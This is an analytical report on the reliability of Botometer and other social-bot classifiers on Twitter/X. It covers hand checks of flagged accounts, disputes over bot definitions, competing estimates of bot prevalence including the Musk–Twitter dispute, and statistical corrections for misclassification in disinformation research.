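Gallwitz and Kreil asked the researchers behind several Botometer studies for their lists of bots, and only Adam Dunn's team, which had studied vaccine posts on Twitter from 2017 to 2019, sent one. Botometer had scored 5.1 million accounts that had posted a vaccine-related keyword, and the team had counted 197,971 of them (3.9%) as bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the list by account ID number and took every 1,500th account, which gave them 132. Eleven no longer existed. For the other 121, they read the posts and conversations, checked when and from which apps the accounts had posted, and tried to find out who owned them.

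They found 116 accounts that humans ran with no sign of automation. Many belonged to health professionals posting under their real names, such as a nurse practitioner in New York, a medical student in Rwanda and a former director at the World Health Organization. Only five accounts used automation:

- a hospital doctor's account, which posted through a commercial service and had gained 11 followers in a year;
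- a feed of research jobs in the Netherlands;
- an account that posted links to websites about pit bulls;
- an account that retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy;
- an account with six followers that shared airline news.

None of the five was trying to spread criticism of vaccines.

That is a precision of about 4%, though given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Twitter may have removed some of the eleven deleted accounts for being bots, but even if all eleven were bots, precision would be only 12%.

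Botometer wrongly flagged only about 3.7% of the people in the collection, a specificity of over 96%. This still produced around 190,000 false positives because the collection was so large and contained few bots that Botometer could find. Gallwitz and Kreil did not examine any unflagged accounts, so their check doesn't show how many bots Botometer missed.

The two judges were not neutral, having argued in a newspaper three years earlier that there was no evidence that social bots existed. They also did not have anyone else label the accounts independently. However, they published the name of every account with a comment on each, so others can check their work, and a former WHO director with a real name and career is easy to identify as human.

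Other researchers have checked Botometer's output by hand, with similar results. Gallwitz and Kreil describe two such checks, both from studies of Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to false news, describes another.

| Collection | Flagged accounts checked | Judged to be bots |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine posts, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
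| Debate about wearing masks | 29 | 0 |
| Opinions on vaccines during the pandemic | 68 | 1 |
| French study of false news | 272 | 11 |

In total, 17 of the 490 flagged accounts were bots, or 3.5%. The French researchers used a low threshold of 0.4, which made many of their flags weak, and they kept all 272 accounts in their sample. In the mask study, the 29 flagged accounts came from a random sample of 500 users, in which the researchers found no bots.

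One study, however, suggests that Botometer can work reasonably well on some selections of accounts. *Characterizing the role of bots’ in polarized stance on social media* (2022) compared Botometer's labels with the researchers' own for the top ten accounts for each topic and stance, and found substantial agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. But the researchers used hints from another automated detector when labelling, so their judgements were not fully independent, and kappa does not measure the share of flagged accounts that were bots.

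### The kinds of account that get flagged

Botometer's developers knew about several kinds of false positive from the start. Varol and colleagues had four volunteers label 3,000 accounts, spread evenly across the range of bot scores, and compared the labels with the classifier's. The classifier wrongly flagged 15% of the human accounts and missed 11% of the bots. If 15% of all accounts were bots, about half of the accounts flagged at those rates would be human.

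They then examined a sample of the disagreements. Combining their list with the later checks gives six kinds of account that Botometer tends to flag wrongly. The explanations below are likely, but nobody has tested most of them directly.

Varol and colleagues found that the classifier mislabelled organisational and promotional accounts. Such accounts often have several operators, who sometimes use posting tools, and this misleads the classifier. The flagged accounts in the vaccine sample included the World Association for Medical Law, the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy and a Wisconsin farming newspaper.

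The problem persists in newer detectors. *MAG-Bot* uses several AI agents to audit each account, and they are more likely than a single auditor to flag accounts that consistently present a professional or institutional identity. They therefore find more bots, but also flag more institutional accounts that people run. Researchers could reduce such errors by running an organisation classifier such as M3 first and examining the organisations separately.

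**Accounts with one post.** Gallwitz and Kreil also examined followers of German political parties who had been flagged as bots, and more than a fifth of these had posted only once. One had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got a reply. Gallwitz and Kreil reproduced the error by opening a new account and posting once, after which the account received a bot score close to the maximum.

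Many of Botometer's features measure variation, and a single post has none, so a new user who has posted only once may look like an extremely repetitive bot on these features. Many of the spammers in the training data also had very new accounts. Researchers can mostly avoid this error by requiring a minimum number of posts, as McCorriston and colleagues did for organisations.

**Dormant accounts.** Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whose scores were above 0.76. Most were largely inactive and hadn't posted during the study. A person who opened an account years ago, follows a few hundred others and never posts looks much like a bought fake follower. By May 2022, Botometer's website carried a warning that scores for inactive accounts might be inaccurate.

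*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) found the same pattern in Botometer's logs from 2020 to 2023. Among accounts that at least five different users had checked on the same day, dormant ones had a median score of 0.76, the highest of any group, compared with 0.48 for accounts that mostly wrote replies. Some of the dormant accounts may have been abandoned bots, so this is weaker evidence than the check on the politicians.

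**Cross-posters.** Botometer flagged the account of the Christian Democrats' local branch in Villingen-Schwenningen, Germany, a real example of the party branch in the first section. The account often shares posts from the branch's Facebook and Instagram pages. Six other followers of German parties had posted at least once from a mobile game. Such games typically reward players for advertising their progress. Posts like these often have standard wording and a link, as spam does.

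Varol and colleagues suspected that some accounts belonged to people who no longer used Twitter but whose connected apps kept cross-posting to it. Such an account is a bot by this report's definition, because software does nearly all of its posting, even though its owner never meant to run one.

**Very active people.** Varol and colleagues found that the classifier flagged some unusually active people, who tended to retweet a lot. Retweeting takes less effort than writing, so an enthusiast can retweet at a rate that looks automatic. The mask study likewise described many of its 29 false positives as simply hyperactive.

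In Elmas's data, bot scores vary with the type of activity. Among 563,000 accounts that members of the public had checked, the typical share of replies fell from 41% at the lowest scores to 2% at the highest. The share of retweets rose from 28% at the lowest scores to 57% at scores around 0.6, then fell again. Someone who mostly replies to others will therefore tend to get a lower score than someone who mostly retweets a political party.

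Varol and colleagues found that their models tended to give high bot scores to people who posted in more than one language. The models used the number of languages as a feature. The team added the universal score to reduce these errors.

The universal score did not solve the problem for German politicians, but language may not be the main reason. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser compared these politicians with the 928 mostly English-language bots, the English score had an AUC of 0.82 and the universal score 0.77. The English score did worse only in the comparison with the 27 German-language bots, which are too few to support a firm conclusion. Most of the flagged politicians were inactive, so dormancy could explain a good part of the gap between Germans and Americans.

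Botometer let users report whether an account was a bot, a human or a cyborg. Elmas counted 5,710 responses, of which 62% were "human". Most explanations for that answer were that the account was the user's own or that they knew its owner. The 62% can't be converted into an error rate, because people wrongly labelled as bots have a much stronger reason to respond than people labelled correctly.

### When a false positive depends on the definition

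Cresci and colleagues, two of whom helped build Botometer, dispute much of Gallwitz and Kreil's evidence. They argue that public figures' accounts aren't typical of ordinary users' because social media teams usually run them. Results on such accounts could therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's figures give this some support. Botometer flagged about 5% of the German politicians at the 0.76 threshold, but apparently under 2% of the other people in the study. However, its training data included many of those other people, which probably lowered their rate. The argument also seems weaker for dpa staff, since most agency employees presumably write their own posts, and it does not apply to the vaccine sample, which came from everyone who had used certain words.

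Cresci and colleagues also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their definition of a bot from one analysis to the next without publishing any rules for labelling. For example, they say that Gallwitz and Kreil label as human both newswire accounts that post headlines automatically and people who cross-post through apps, and that they ignore suspended accounts in one analysis but count them as human in another.

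Gallwitz and Kreil say Botometer misclassified the Reuters account, yet they count an automated feed of job advertisements among the five accounts in the vaccine sample that might be bots. If bots are defined by automation, both accounts are bots and Botometer was right to flag Reuters. By the same definition, it was wrong to flag @POTUS, another of their examples, if White House staff write and send its posts themselves.

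The other two criticisms have little effect on the vaccine result. Counting all the deleted accounts as bots raises precision only to 12%, as shown above. Cross-posting could matter more among the followers of German parties, but Gallwitz and Kreil name only eight of 109 accounts as having posted through Facebook, Instagram or a game. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues had suggested that automation by politicians might explain the false positives. One of the 27 flagged politicians had linked her Facebook and Twitter accounts so that everything she posted on one appeared on the other, but the remaining 26 showed no sign of automation.

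Cresci and colleagues think an evaluator should use the detector's definition of a bot, which for Botometer includes partly automated accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil instead define a social bot as an automated account that poses as a person to steer a discussion, and they found none that fit. Botometer was not designed to find only such accounts, so this part of their result is weak evidence of how well it works.

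Many of the studies that used Botometer claimed to have found social bots, and readers took that to mean fake people. Botometer is correct when it labels a newswire feed a bot, but counting that feed in a study of fake people is an error. *Navigating Ambiguities*, a review of communication research by Meng, Wang and Peng, reports a frequent mismatch between the detection methods that researchers use and the types of bot that they study. An evaluator judging whether a study's conclusion is sound should therefore use the definition of a bot in that conclusion.

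The table compares the main results under a wide definition of a bot, which counts any automation, and a narrow one, which counts only software that poses as a person.

| Accounts that Botometer flagged | Wide definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| 27 politicians | 26 wrong | 27 wrong |
| 121 accounts in the vaccine sample | 116 wrong | 121 wrong |
| Reuters | Right | Wrong |
| Local party branch that cross-posts | Right | Wrong |

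The results for the politicians and the vaccine sample hold under either definition, because nearly all of those accounts showed no automation at all. The scores are also unstable under either definition, since the same account crossed the same threshold on different days. Botometer's low sensitivity to the 928 openly automated accounts counts as a failure only under the wide definition. Under the narrow one, those accounts aren't bots, so leaving them unflagged was correct.

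Under the wide definition, the actual false positive rates could be lower than the reported 47% for Congress in 2018 and 35.9% for dpa's staff. Some of those accounts may have used scheduling tools or automatic links to other sites, and Gallwitz and Kreil do not report checking them one by one. The size of any overestimate is unknown.

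## How many accounts are bots

Published estimates of the share of Twitter accounts that are bots range from about 5% to more than 20%. They differ partly because researchers divided by different totals, and partly because most of them counted the accounts a classifier flagged without correcting for its mistakes.

### A share of what?

The share of bots on a platform depends on whether one counts accounts or posts. If 5% of accounts are bots and each bot posts five times as often as a person, bots write 21% of the posts. The share of accounts that are bots also depends on whether the total includes accounts that nobody has used for years.

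Twitter reported its own measure of users, monetisable daily active users (mDAU). In its letter to shareholders for the last quarter of 2021, Twitter (2022) defined these as the people, organisations and other accounts that logged in on a given day through its website, an app that can show adverts, or a paid product. There were 217 million of them on an average day. An earthquake alert account that posts only through the API is a bot, but it should fall outside this total because it never opens the website or the app. An estimate of bots as a share of mDAU therefore leaves out some of the most automated accounts on the platform.

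Researchers have also misunderstood what Twitter counted. Varol and colleagues, whose estimate lies behind the 15% base rate that Botometer assumes, write that Twitter estimated in a 2014 filing that between 5% and 8.5% of its users were bots. But the 8.5% referred to the 23 million of Twitter's 271 million monthly users whose apps may have contacted its servers for updates without the user doing anything, as when a phone refreshes the timeline overnight. According to Marketing-Interactive, Twitter clarified that it was a mistake to call these users bots. Marketing Week's *Twitter admits 8.5% of its users are bots* (2014) still has the mistake in its title, though the article also gives Twitter's separate estimate that fewer than 5% of accounts were false or spam.

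### Fourteen million active accounts

Varol and colleagues estimated the share of bots among active accounts. For three months from October 2015, they monitored a stream of about 10% of public posts. They kept the roughly 14 million accounts that had English-language profiles and had posted at least 200 times in total and at least 90 times during those months. Their estimate therefore doesn't cover people who only read Twitter or post once a week. If bots post more than people do, these posting minimums also raised the bots' share of the sample.

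The 3,000 hand-labelled accounts from the previous section came from these 14 million. To choose them, the team scored all 14 million with a forest trained on the honeypot spammers, divided the scores into ten bands, and picked 300 accounts at random from each. The volunteers labelled accounts as human, bot or undecided, and the team dropped the undecided ones. The volunteers had examples of both types but no precise rules. They spent an average of 33 seconds on an account they judged human and 37 seconds on one they judged a bot.

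When two people labelled the same account, they agreed 75% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41. These figures imply that two people guessing at random, but using each label as often as the volunteers did, would have agreed about 58% of the time. Varol and colleagues write that the results suggest "high confidence in the annotation process", which seems generous.

The estimated share of bots is the fraction of the 14 million accounts that scored above a threshold, chosen to give the highest accuracy on labelled accounts. A model trained only on the honeypot accounts gave 9%, one trained only on the newly labelled accounts gave up to 15%, and mixtures of the two gave figures in between. The range of 9% to 15% therefore shows how much the estimate changes with the training data, and is not a margin of error.

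Varol and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the age of the honeypot accounts, which include none of the newer, more sophisticated bots. They add that even 15% may be too low, because some bots may have fooled the volunteers. But volunteers can also mistake people for bots, which would make the estimate too high.

The classifier's errors are a bigger problem. At the error rate given in the previous section (15% of people wrongly flagged), it would flag 15% of a population that contained no bots, which is as high as the paper's highest estimate of the share of accounts that are bots.

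These error rates can't apply to all 14 million accounts. Most people scored around 0.1, where the classifier rarely makes mistakes, but the labelled sample contained as many accounts from the difficult middle of the scale as from the bottom. So the false positive rate among all 14 million must have been lower than 15%, though nobody knows by how much.

Varol and colleagues give one error rate for the whole population. When they weighted each band by the number of accounts in it, the honeypot model agreed with the human labels on 86% of accounts. It disagreed on the other 14%, a larger share than the 9% it classified as bots.

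If the 9% flag rate and the 14% error rate come from the same threshold, the volunteers could have called anywhere from 5% to 23% of the accounts bots. The share is 5% if every flag is wrong, because false flags then make up 9 points of the error and missed bots the other 5. It is 23% if every flag is right and the model missed another 14%. The accuracy in each band makes the upper half of that range more likely, but that accuracy measures agreement with volunteers who often disagreed with each other.

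### Twitter's figure and the dispute with Musk

Twitter estimated in the same shareholder letter that false or spam accounts "represented fewer than 5% of our mDAU during the quarter". It added that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the true number could be higher.

Twitter (2022) described its method in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that June. Every quarter, trained staff reviewed thousands of accounts picked at random from the mDAU. Several people judged each account independently, using public posts and private data such as contact details and how the account was registered. An account counted as false or spam if it broke any of Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation.

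Twitter's 5% figure covers accounts that break those rules, whether or not they are automated, so citing it as an estimate of bots misquotes it. The figure could include a paid troll who types every post under an invented name, but it would leave out a weather bot that follows the rules.

Twitter's sampling was better than anything outsiders have done. If the true share were 5%, a random sample of 5,000 accounts would estimate it to within about 0.6 percentage points, and Twitter's reviewers had evidence that academics cannot see. However, Twitter published only an upper limit, not the estimate itself or the reviewers' error rates. It also had a financial interest in a low figure, because its user numbers helped it sell adverts.

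Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022 and soon complained that it had far more bots than it admitted, according to iTnews Asia's *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts*. In May he put the share of bots at 20%. On 8 July he tried to withdraw from the deal, saying the real figure was "wildly higher" than 5%. In his termination letter he also accused Twitter of counting suspended accounts in its monetisable daily active users (mDAU). Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase.

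At a hearing in September, a lawyer for Twitter told the judge that two of Musk's data scientists had put the share of fake accounts at 5.3% and 11% in early July (Reuters, *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts*, 2022). The 5.3% came from CounterAction and the 11% from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells bot detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk researchers failed to find enough bots to justify end of Twitter deal*. Both figures were well below 20%, and CounterAction's was almost the same as Twitter's ceiling.

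Cyabra published an estimate of 13.7% in May, based on public data. KVIA reports that Musk's team then hired it to do a second analysis with the "firehose", the full stream of posts. Cyabra's second estimate was 11% of the total user base, with roughly 80% confidence. CounterAction gave its 5.3% estimate with 90% confidence. These confidence levels mean little without an interval around each estimate. "11%, with 80% confidence" could mean between 10% and 12%, or between 5% and 17%.

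Cyabra's 11% does not contradict Twitter's figure either, because it is a share of a different total. Suppose daily users were half of the accounts Cyabra counted. If 5% of the daily users and 17% of the rest were fake, the overall share would be 11%.

Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, so no court decided who was right. He also took the company private, and X no longer publishes the quarterly reports that used to include the estimate.

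### Estimates from single conversations

Most academic figures describe the accounts in one conversation, which researchers collected by hashtag or keyword. Ferrara's 2022 survey, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, combines several of these into an estimate for Twitter as a whole. It puts spam and false accounts at 9% to 21% of accounts, with an average of "approximately 12.5% plus or minus 2%". The studies that it draws on include these:

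| Conversation | Bots as a share of accounts | Bots' share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2016 | 14.4% | 18.5% |
| Leak of emails from Macron's campaign, 2017 | 18% | Not given |
| Catalan independence referendum, 2017 | Not given | 23.6% |
| US midterm elections, 2018 | 21.1% | 30.6% |

These accounts are not a representative sample of Twitter. Bots are probably more common among them than elsewhere, because people who use bots to influence an election will put them where it is being discussed. The survey's only figure for Twitter more broadly is 9% to 15%, from a paper Ferrara co-wrote with Varol and others.

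The survey's average of 12.5% is also hard to reproduce. If we take 12% as the middle of Varol and colleagues' range, the mean of the four account figures is about 16.5%, and the survey contains no calculation that gives 12.5%. Its column for accuracy and confidence wrongly lists 99.4% for the study of the 2018 midterms. That figure is the share of accounts without a bot score that Twitter had suspended, not the classifier's accuracy.

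Ferrara wrote or co-wrote at least three of the four studies that have a figure for accounts. According to the survey's author note, he was also the trial expert on spam and false accounts for the Delaware court in Twitter's case against Musk. The note has no information on whether either side paid him. The estimate is not an independent check on the original studies, though it may still be correct.

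More recent figures also describe accounts in particular conversations. For GZERO Media's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets*, Cyabra analysed five of Musk's posts about the 2024 US election and classified about 20% of the accounts that interacted with them as bots. *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics* (2025), by Lynnette Ng and Kathleen Carley, also reports about 20%, for accounts that discussed seven global events. Its data cover roughly 200 million users, so sampling error is negligible, but a larger sample does not lower a classifier's error rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of people in a sample of 2,000, it will still do so in a sample of 200 million.

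There seems to be no 2025 or 2026 estimate of how many accounts are bots across X as a whole that is based on a random sample of accounts. Outsiders would now have to pay X to collect such a sample.

### How a threshold assumes the answer

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting flagged accounts is circular, and that better data would not help. An ideal classifier flags an account when it is more likely to be a bot than a person. In their notation, where x stands for the account's features, that happens when:

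P(bot) × P(x | bot) > (1 − P(bot)) × P(x | human)

Suppose an account's features are three times as common among bots as among people. The odds that it is a bot are 3 to 1 if half of all accounts are bots, so the classifier should flag it, but only 1 to 3 if one account in ten is a bot, in which case it should not. To choose the best threshold, a researcher therefore has to know the base rate, P(bot), which is what the study is meant to estimate.

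Botometer's complete automation probability has the same problem, because its assumed base rate came from counting accounts that an earlier version of Botometer flagged.

Gallwitz and Kreil illustrate the argument with a well-known German study by Keller and Klinger, who used Botometer on 838,026 followers of seven political parties around the 2017 federal election. Using an unusually strict threshold of 0.76, Keller and Klinger reported that the share of social bots rose from 7.1% before the campaign to 9.9% during it, which would be about 83,000 accounts.

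In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers again and found 521,991 accounts that had posted at least once. Botometer flagged 270,572 of them (51.8%) as bots at the same threshold, and 67% at the more common threshold of 0.5. They sorted the 270,572 accounts by score, examined every 2,500th by hand, and judged none of these 109 to be a bot.

The share of bots among the parties' followers very probably did not rise from a tenth to half in 20 months. Botometer had moved to version 3 between the two studies, so a score of 0.76 probably did not mean the same thing in both. Dormant accounts and accounts with one post were also common among the flagged followers.

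Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots among the followers is zero, but their sample does not rule out some. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts were bots, a sample of 109 would still have a 5% chance of containing none. At that rate there would be about 7,300 bots, or 1.4% of the followers, plus any among the accounts that Botometer did not flag, which nobody checked.

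The circularity argument applies to studies that simply count flags, but Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they say it leaves little hope of estimating prevalence with tools like Botometer. Even an imperfect classifier with a fixed threshold will flag a larger share of accounts in a population with a larger share of bots, as long as it is more likely to flag a bot than a person. A researcher who knows its false positive and false negative rates can work back to the base rate.

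### Correcting the count

The standard way to do this comes from medicine, where a screening test has the same problem. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978. Write p for the share of accounts that the classifier flags. This is made up of the bots it catches and the people it wrongly flags:

p = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Solving for the base rate π gives:

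π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the share of accounts that the classifier would flag if there were no bots, and the denominator corrects for the bots it misses. The correction works for any kind of account. For example, the balanced version of Humanizr would flag about 19% of accounts in a population where 9.4% belong to organisations, and the formula converts that 19% back to 9.4%.

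Varol and colleagues' error rates give a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.85. Correcting for these errors changes their upper estimate of 15% to (0.15 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.74, which is zero, and their lower estimate of 9% to −8%. The share of bots cannot be negative, so the error rates, which come from a sample spread evenly across the scores, do not hold for the 14 million accounts.

The table shows what the true share would be with lower false positive rates, if the classifier still caught 89% of bots.

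| People wrongly flagged | True share if 9% flagged | True share if 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 11.9% |
| 10% | Impossible | 6.3% |
| 15% | Impossible | 0% |

The true share could also be higher than the flagged share. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of people but caught only half of the bots, a flagged share of 15% would mean 22% of accounts were bots. Varol and colleagues' figures are compatible with all of these answers, so their estimate of 9% to 15% is much less certain than it sounds.

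The same calculation applies to the leak of emails from Macron's campaign, where the classifier was 92% accurate in tests and flagged 18% of accounts. If it made errors at the same rate on bots and people, about 12% of the accounts would be bots. A classifier that caught 90% of bots and wrongly flagged 10% of people would flag 20% of accounts, the share Ng and Carley report, if only 12.5% were bots.

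The method's weakness is that it needs error rates from the population under study. Rates from a published test set are usually too favourable, since classifiers do worse on collections they haven't seen. When bots are rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on specificity, and an error of one percentage point in specificity changes the estimate by more than a point.

### Calibrating for a community

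In *BotPercent*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2023) try to estimate the share of bots in a community directly. They combine two language models, four graph neural networks and two classifiers that use profile features, all trained on nine merged collections with about 1.2 million accounts.

They then calibrate each model, because a classifier can rank accounts well and still be overconfident. If a model gives 100 accounts a 90% probability of being bots but only 70 of them are, its probabilities are too extreme. To correct this, they use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number chosen so that the probabilities fit accounts held back from training. Finally, they combine the models with a weighted sum.

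In ten test communities of 10,000 accounts, half of them bots, the calibrated method overestimated the share of bots by 3.9% on average, compared with 23.8% without calibration. It also stayed close to the true share in communities resampled to contain between 10% and 90% bots. Yet it labelled only 73% of individual accounts correctly. An estimate of a total can be much more accurate than the labels behind it, because wrongly flagged people and missed bots partly cancel out.

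The results warrant caution for three reasons. First, the ten test communities came from TwiBot-22, which also supplied most of the training accounts. Second, a neural network produced most of TwiBot-22's labels, so the method could do well on this test by learning how that network labels accounts. Third, many of the real communities had estimated bot shares outside the tested range. Among accounts discussing immigration and healthcare, for example, the estimated share averaged just under 7%, below the lowest share in the tests.

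The third reason is the formula's last step, which turns each calibrated probability into a yes or no and counts the yeses. Suppose that 100 accounts each have a 30% chance of being a bot. About 30 of them are bots, but the formula counts none, because each probability is below the 50% threshold. Averaging the probabilities would give the right answer without a threshold.

Tan and colleagues used their system on two polls that Musk held on Twitter in late 2022. They estimate that 8% to 14% of the accounts that liked, reposted or commented on the polls were bots, and conclude that bots could have changed both outcomes. In the first poll, 51.8% voted to let Donald Trump back onto the platform. If 14% of all votes came from bots, more than about 63% of the bots would have had to vote yes for most humans to have voted no.

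In the second poll, 57.5% voted for Musk to step down as head of Twitter. Even if bots cast 14% of the votes and all of them voted yes, 50.6% of human voters would also have voted yes, so by Tan and colleagues' figures, bots could not have changed the result. Twitter did not reveal who had voted, so the share of bots among the voters is unknown.

### Checking a random sample by hand

The most direct method is to pick accounts at random from the collection, look at each one and count the bots. This needs no classifier and no assumption about the base rate. The margin of error depends on n, the number of accounts checked. With 95% confidence, it is about:

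1.96 × √(π(1 − π) / n)

If the researchers find no bots, this formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. A common rule of thumb is that the true share is then below 3/n.

| Accounts checked | Margin if 5% are bots | Upper limit if there are none in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 points | 3% |
| 500 | ±1.9 points | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | ±1.0 point | 0.15% |

In the mask study from the previous section, the researchers found no bots among 500 random users, so bots probably made up less than 0.6% of that conversation, although Botometer had flagged 5.8%.

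Estimating the share of bots requires checking unflagged accounts as well as flagged ones. In the vaccine collection from the previous section, Botometer flagged 3.9% of accounts, and about 4% of those turned out to be automated, which is 0.16% of the collection. If 1% of the unflagged accounts, which nobody checked, were also bots, the total would be 1.1%, about seven times as high.

Researchers can save effort by using a classifier to choose which accounts to label by hand. They divide the accounts into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and weight each band's bot rate by its share of all accounts. If 90% of accounts have low scores and 1% of those are bots, and the other 10% have high scores and 40% of those are bots, then bots make up 0.9% + 4%, or 4.9%, of all accounts. The classifier's errors don't bias this estimate, because people decide which accounts are bots.

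Varol and colleagues had labelled accounts from every bot-score band and knew how many of the 14 million accounts were in each. They used those counts as weights when calculating accuracy. They could have estimated the share of bots the same way, but they chose a score threshold instead.

Human judgement has a false positive rate as well. If reviewers mistake 3% of people for bots, they will find 3% bots in a population that has none. Reviewers can reduce this error by spending more than half a minute on each account, having several people judge it independently, and publishing the list so that others can check it. Missed bots are harder to fix, since a convincing bot may fool every reviewer who sees only public data.

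### Why removals are not base rates

X has stopped publishing an estimate of false accounts, but it still announces how many it removes. The News International reports that X took down 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that using AI to reply to people "without a human in the loop" went against the company's mission. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X also posted updates on the campaign for 24 hours.

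The 42,000 can't be turned into a share of X's accounts, because the announcement did not include a total. It would be about one in 5,000 of the 217 million daily users that Twitter had at the end of 2021, but it includes only the accounts that X caught. Those removals could be 84% of such accounts if 50,000 existed, or less than 1% if five million did.

Removals also depend on how hard the platform looks for spam. Twitter's *Sharing our latest transparency update, marking decade long commitment* reports that the company issued 2% more anti-spam challenges in the second half of 2021 than in the previous six months. These challenges require a suspicious account to supply a phone number or solve a puzzle, for example. Twitter linked the increase to its own efforts to disrupt spam. A rise in challenges could mean more spam, a more sensitive detector or more staff, so it does not by itself show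 a rise in bots.

The number of bots X removes in a year does not measure the base rate, which describes a single moment. If an operator opens 1,000 new accounts each time X closes the last 1,000, and X acts monthly, X will remove 12,000 accounts a year, though the operator never has more than 1,000 at once. If X acted less often, removals would fall while the number of bots at any time stayed the same.

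## What misclassification does to research on disinformation

Disinformation researchers usually ask questions such as whether bots share more false stories than people do, or reach more readers. To answer them, they flag accounts that score above a threshold as bots and compare them with the rest. Some accounts are always misclassified, and this can hide a real difference or create a false one, depending on which accounts they are.

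### How errors change a comparison

Suppose false stories make up 30% of the links that bots share and 20% of the links that people share, a true gap of 10 percentage points. A classifier's flagged group will contain some people, and its unflagged group some bots. Write b for the bots' figure, h for the people's, P for precision and N for the share of unflagged accounts that are human. If every account counts equally and the errors have nothing to do with what accounts share, the two groups will have these averages:

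flagged = P × b + (1 − P) × h

unflagged = (1 − N) × b + N × h

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap that the researcher sees:

observed gap = (P + N − 1) × (b − h)

In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test of Botometer, with 15% bots and a strict threshold, precision was 59% and sensitivity 20%. Among 1,000 accounts, Botometer would flag 30 of the 150 bots and 21 of the 850 people. Of the 949 accounts it left unflagged, 829 would be human, so N, the share of unflagged accounts that are human, is 87.4%. The multiplier is 0.59 + 0.874 − 1, or 0.46, and the 10-point gap shrinks to about 4.6. The researcher would report that false stories made up 26% of the links from flagged accounts and 21% of the links from the rest.

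Errors of this kind can't reverse a gap unless the classifier does worse than chance. A researcher who finds a difference can therefore trust its direction and treat its size as a minimum. Finding no difference is much less informative. In the vaccine collection that Gallwitz and Kreil re-examined, only about 4% of the flagged accounts used automation. Even if 99% of the unflagged accounts were human, the measured gap would be only 3% of the true one, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 0.3 points.

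Errors have a different effect if they are related to the behaviour under study. For example, a sample might contain 1,000 accounts that all belong to people. One hundred of these people are very active, and 40% of them have shared a false story, compared with 10% of the other 900. The classifier wrongly flags 20% of the very active people and 2% of the rest.

| | Accounts | Very active | Shared a false story |
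|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 53% | 26% |
| Not flagged | 962 | 8% | 12% |

In this example, accounts flagged as bots are twice as likely as unflagged accounts to have shared a false story, though there are no bots in the population. A larger sample would only make this misleading gap more statistically significant. Changing the threshold might not help either, if very active people get higher scores across the whole scale. Comparing accounts with similar levels of activity does help. Among the very active people, the gap disappears because 40% of both the flagged and the unflagged have shared a false story.

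Errors like these are a realistic worry. Varol and colleagues found that their classifier flagged some unusually active people who retweeted a lot as bots, and such people are likely to be prominent in any collection of posts about an election.

### A fifth of election tweets

One of the best-known claims is that bots wrote about a fifth of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. According to a later overview, *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019), the researchers behind this estimate used 23 hashtags and keywords to collect 20.7 million tweets, posted by nearly 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016. They then ran Botometer on the top 50,000 accounts, which had written most of the tweets.

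With a threshold of 0.5, Botometer classified 7,183 of these accounts as likely bots. Another 2,654 had scores too close to the threshold to classify, and the researchers counted the remaining 40,000 or so as human. The likely bots had posted 2.3 million tweets, and the accounts counted as human had posted 10.3 million.

The accounts classified as bots wrote 18% of the scored accounts' tweets, close to a fifth, but only 11% of the 20.7 million tweets in the collection. The claim that bots wrote a fifth of the whole conversation assumes that they were just as prominent among the 2.75 million less active accounts that nobody scored. That may be true, but the study's data can't show it.

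The figure for the top accounts also depends on thousands of individual labels. Counting the undecided accounts as bots would raise the share of bots among the 50,000 from 14% to 20%. If Botometer caught 80% of the bots and wrongly flagged 10% of the people, the actual share would be about 6%.

The flagged accounts posted an average of 324 tweets each, against about 256 for the accounts labelled human. If the classification errors were unrelated to activity, the true difference was larger. But the measured difference is only about a quarter, so a tendency to flag very active people could have produced all of it.

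Estimates of the share of posts that come from bots are especially sensitive to classification errors, because each account counts in proportion to how much it posts. The Pew Research Center published one such estimate in 2018, that automated accounts posted two thirds of the links to popular websites on Twitter. Suppose ten flagged accounts post 100 links each and 500 people post one each. The flagged accounts then post two thirds of the links. If three of the ten turn out to be journalists who post by hand, the bots' share falls to 47%, although the classifier was wrong about only three of the 510 accounts.

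Pew's estimate is of automated accounts, so it should include a newspaper feed that posts its own headlines. The figure would therefore be poor evidence about disinformation even if every account were labelled correctly.

### Links to low-credibility sites

The most detailed case for bots' importance comes from the team behind Botometer. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature Communications*, 2018) analyses links to articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as unreliable. The data include every public tweet that linked to those articles between May 2016 and March 2017, about 13.6 million. Two reviewers read samples of the articles and found fewer than 15% to be accurate.

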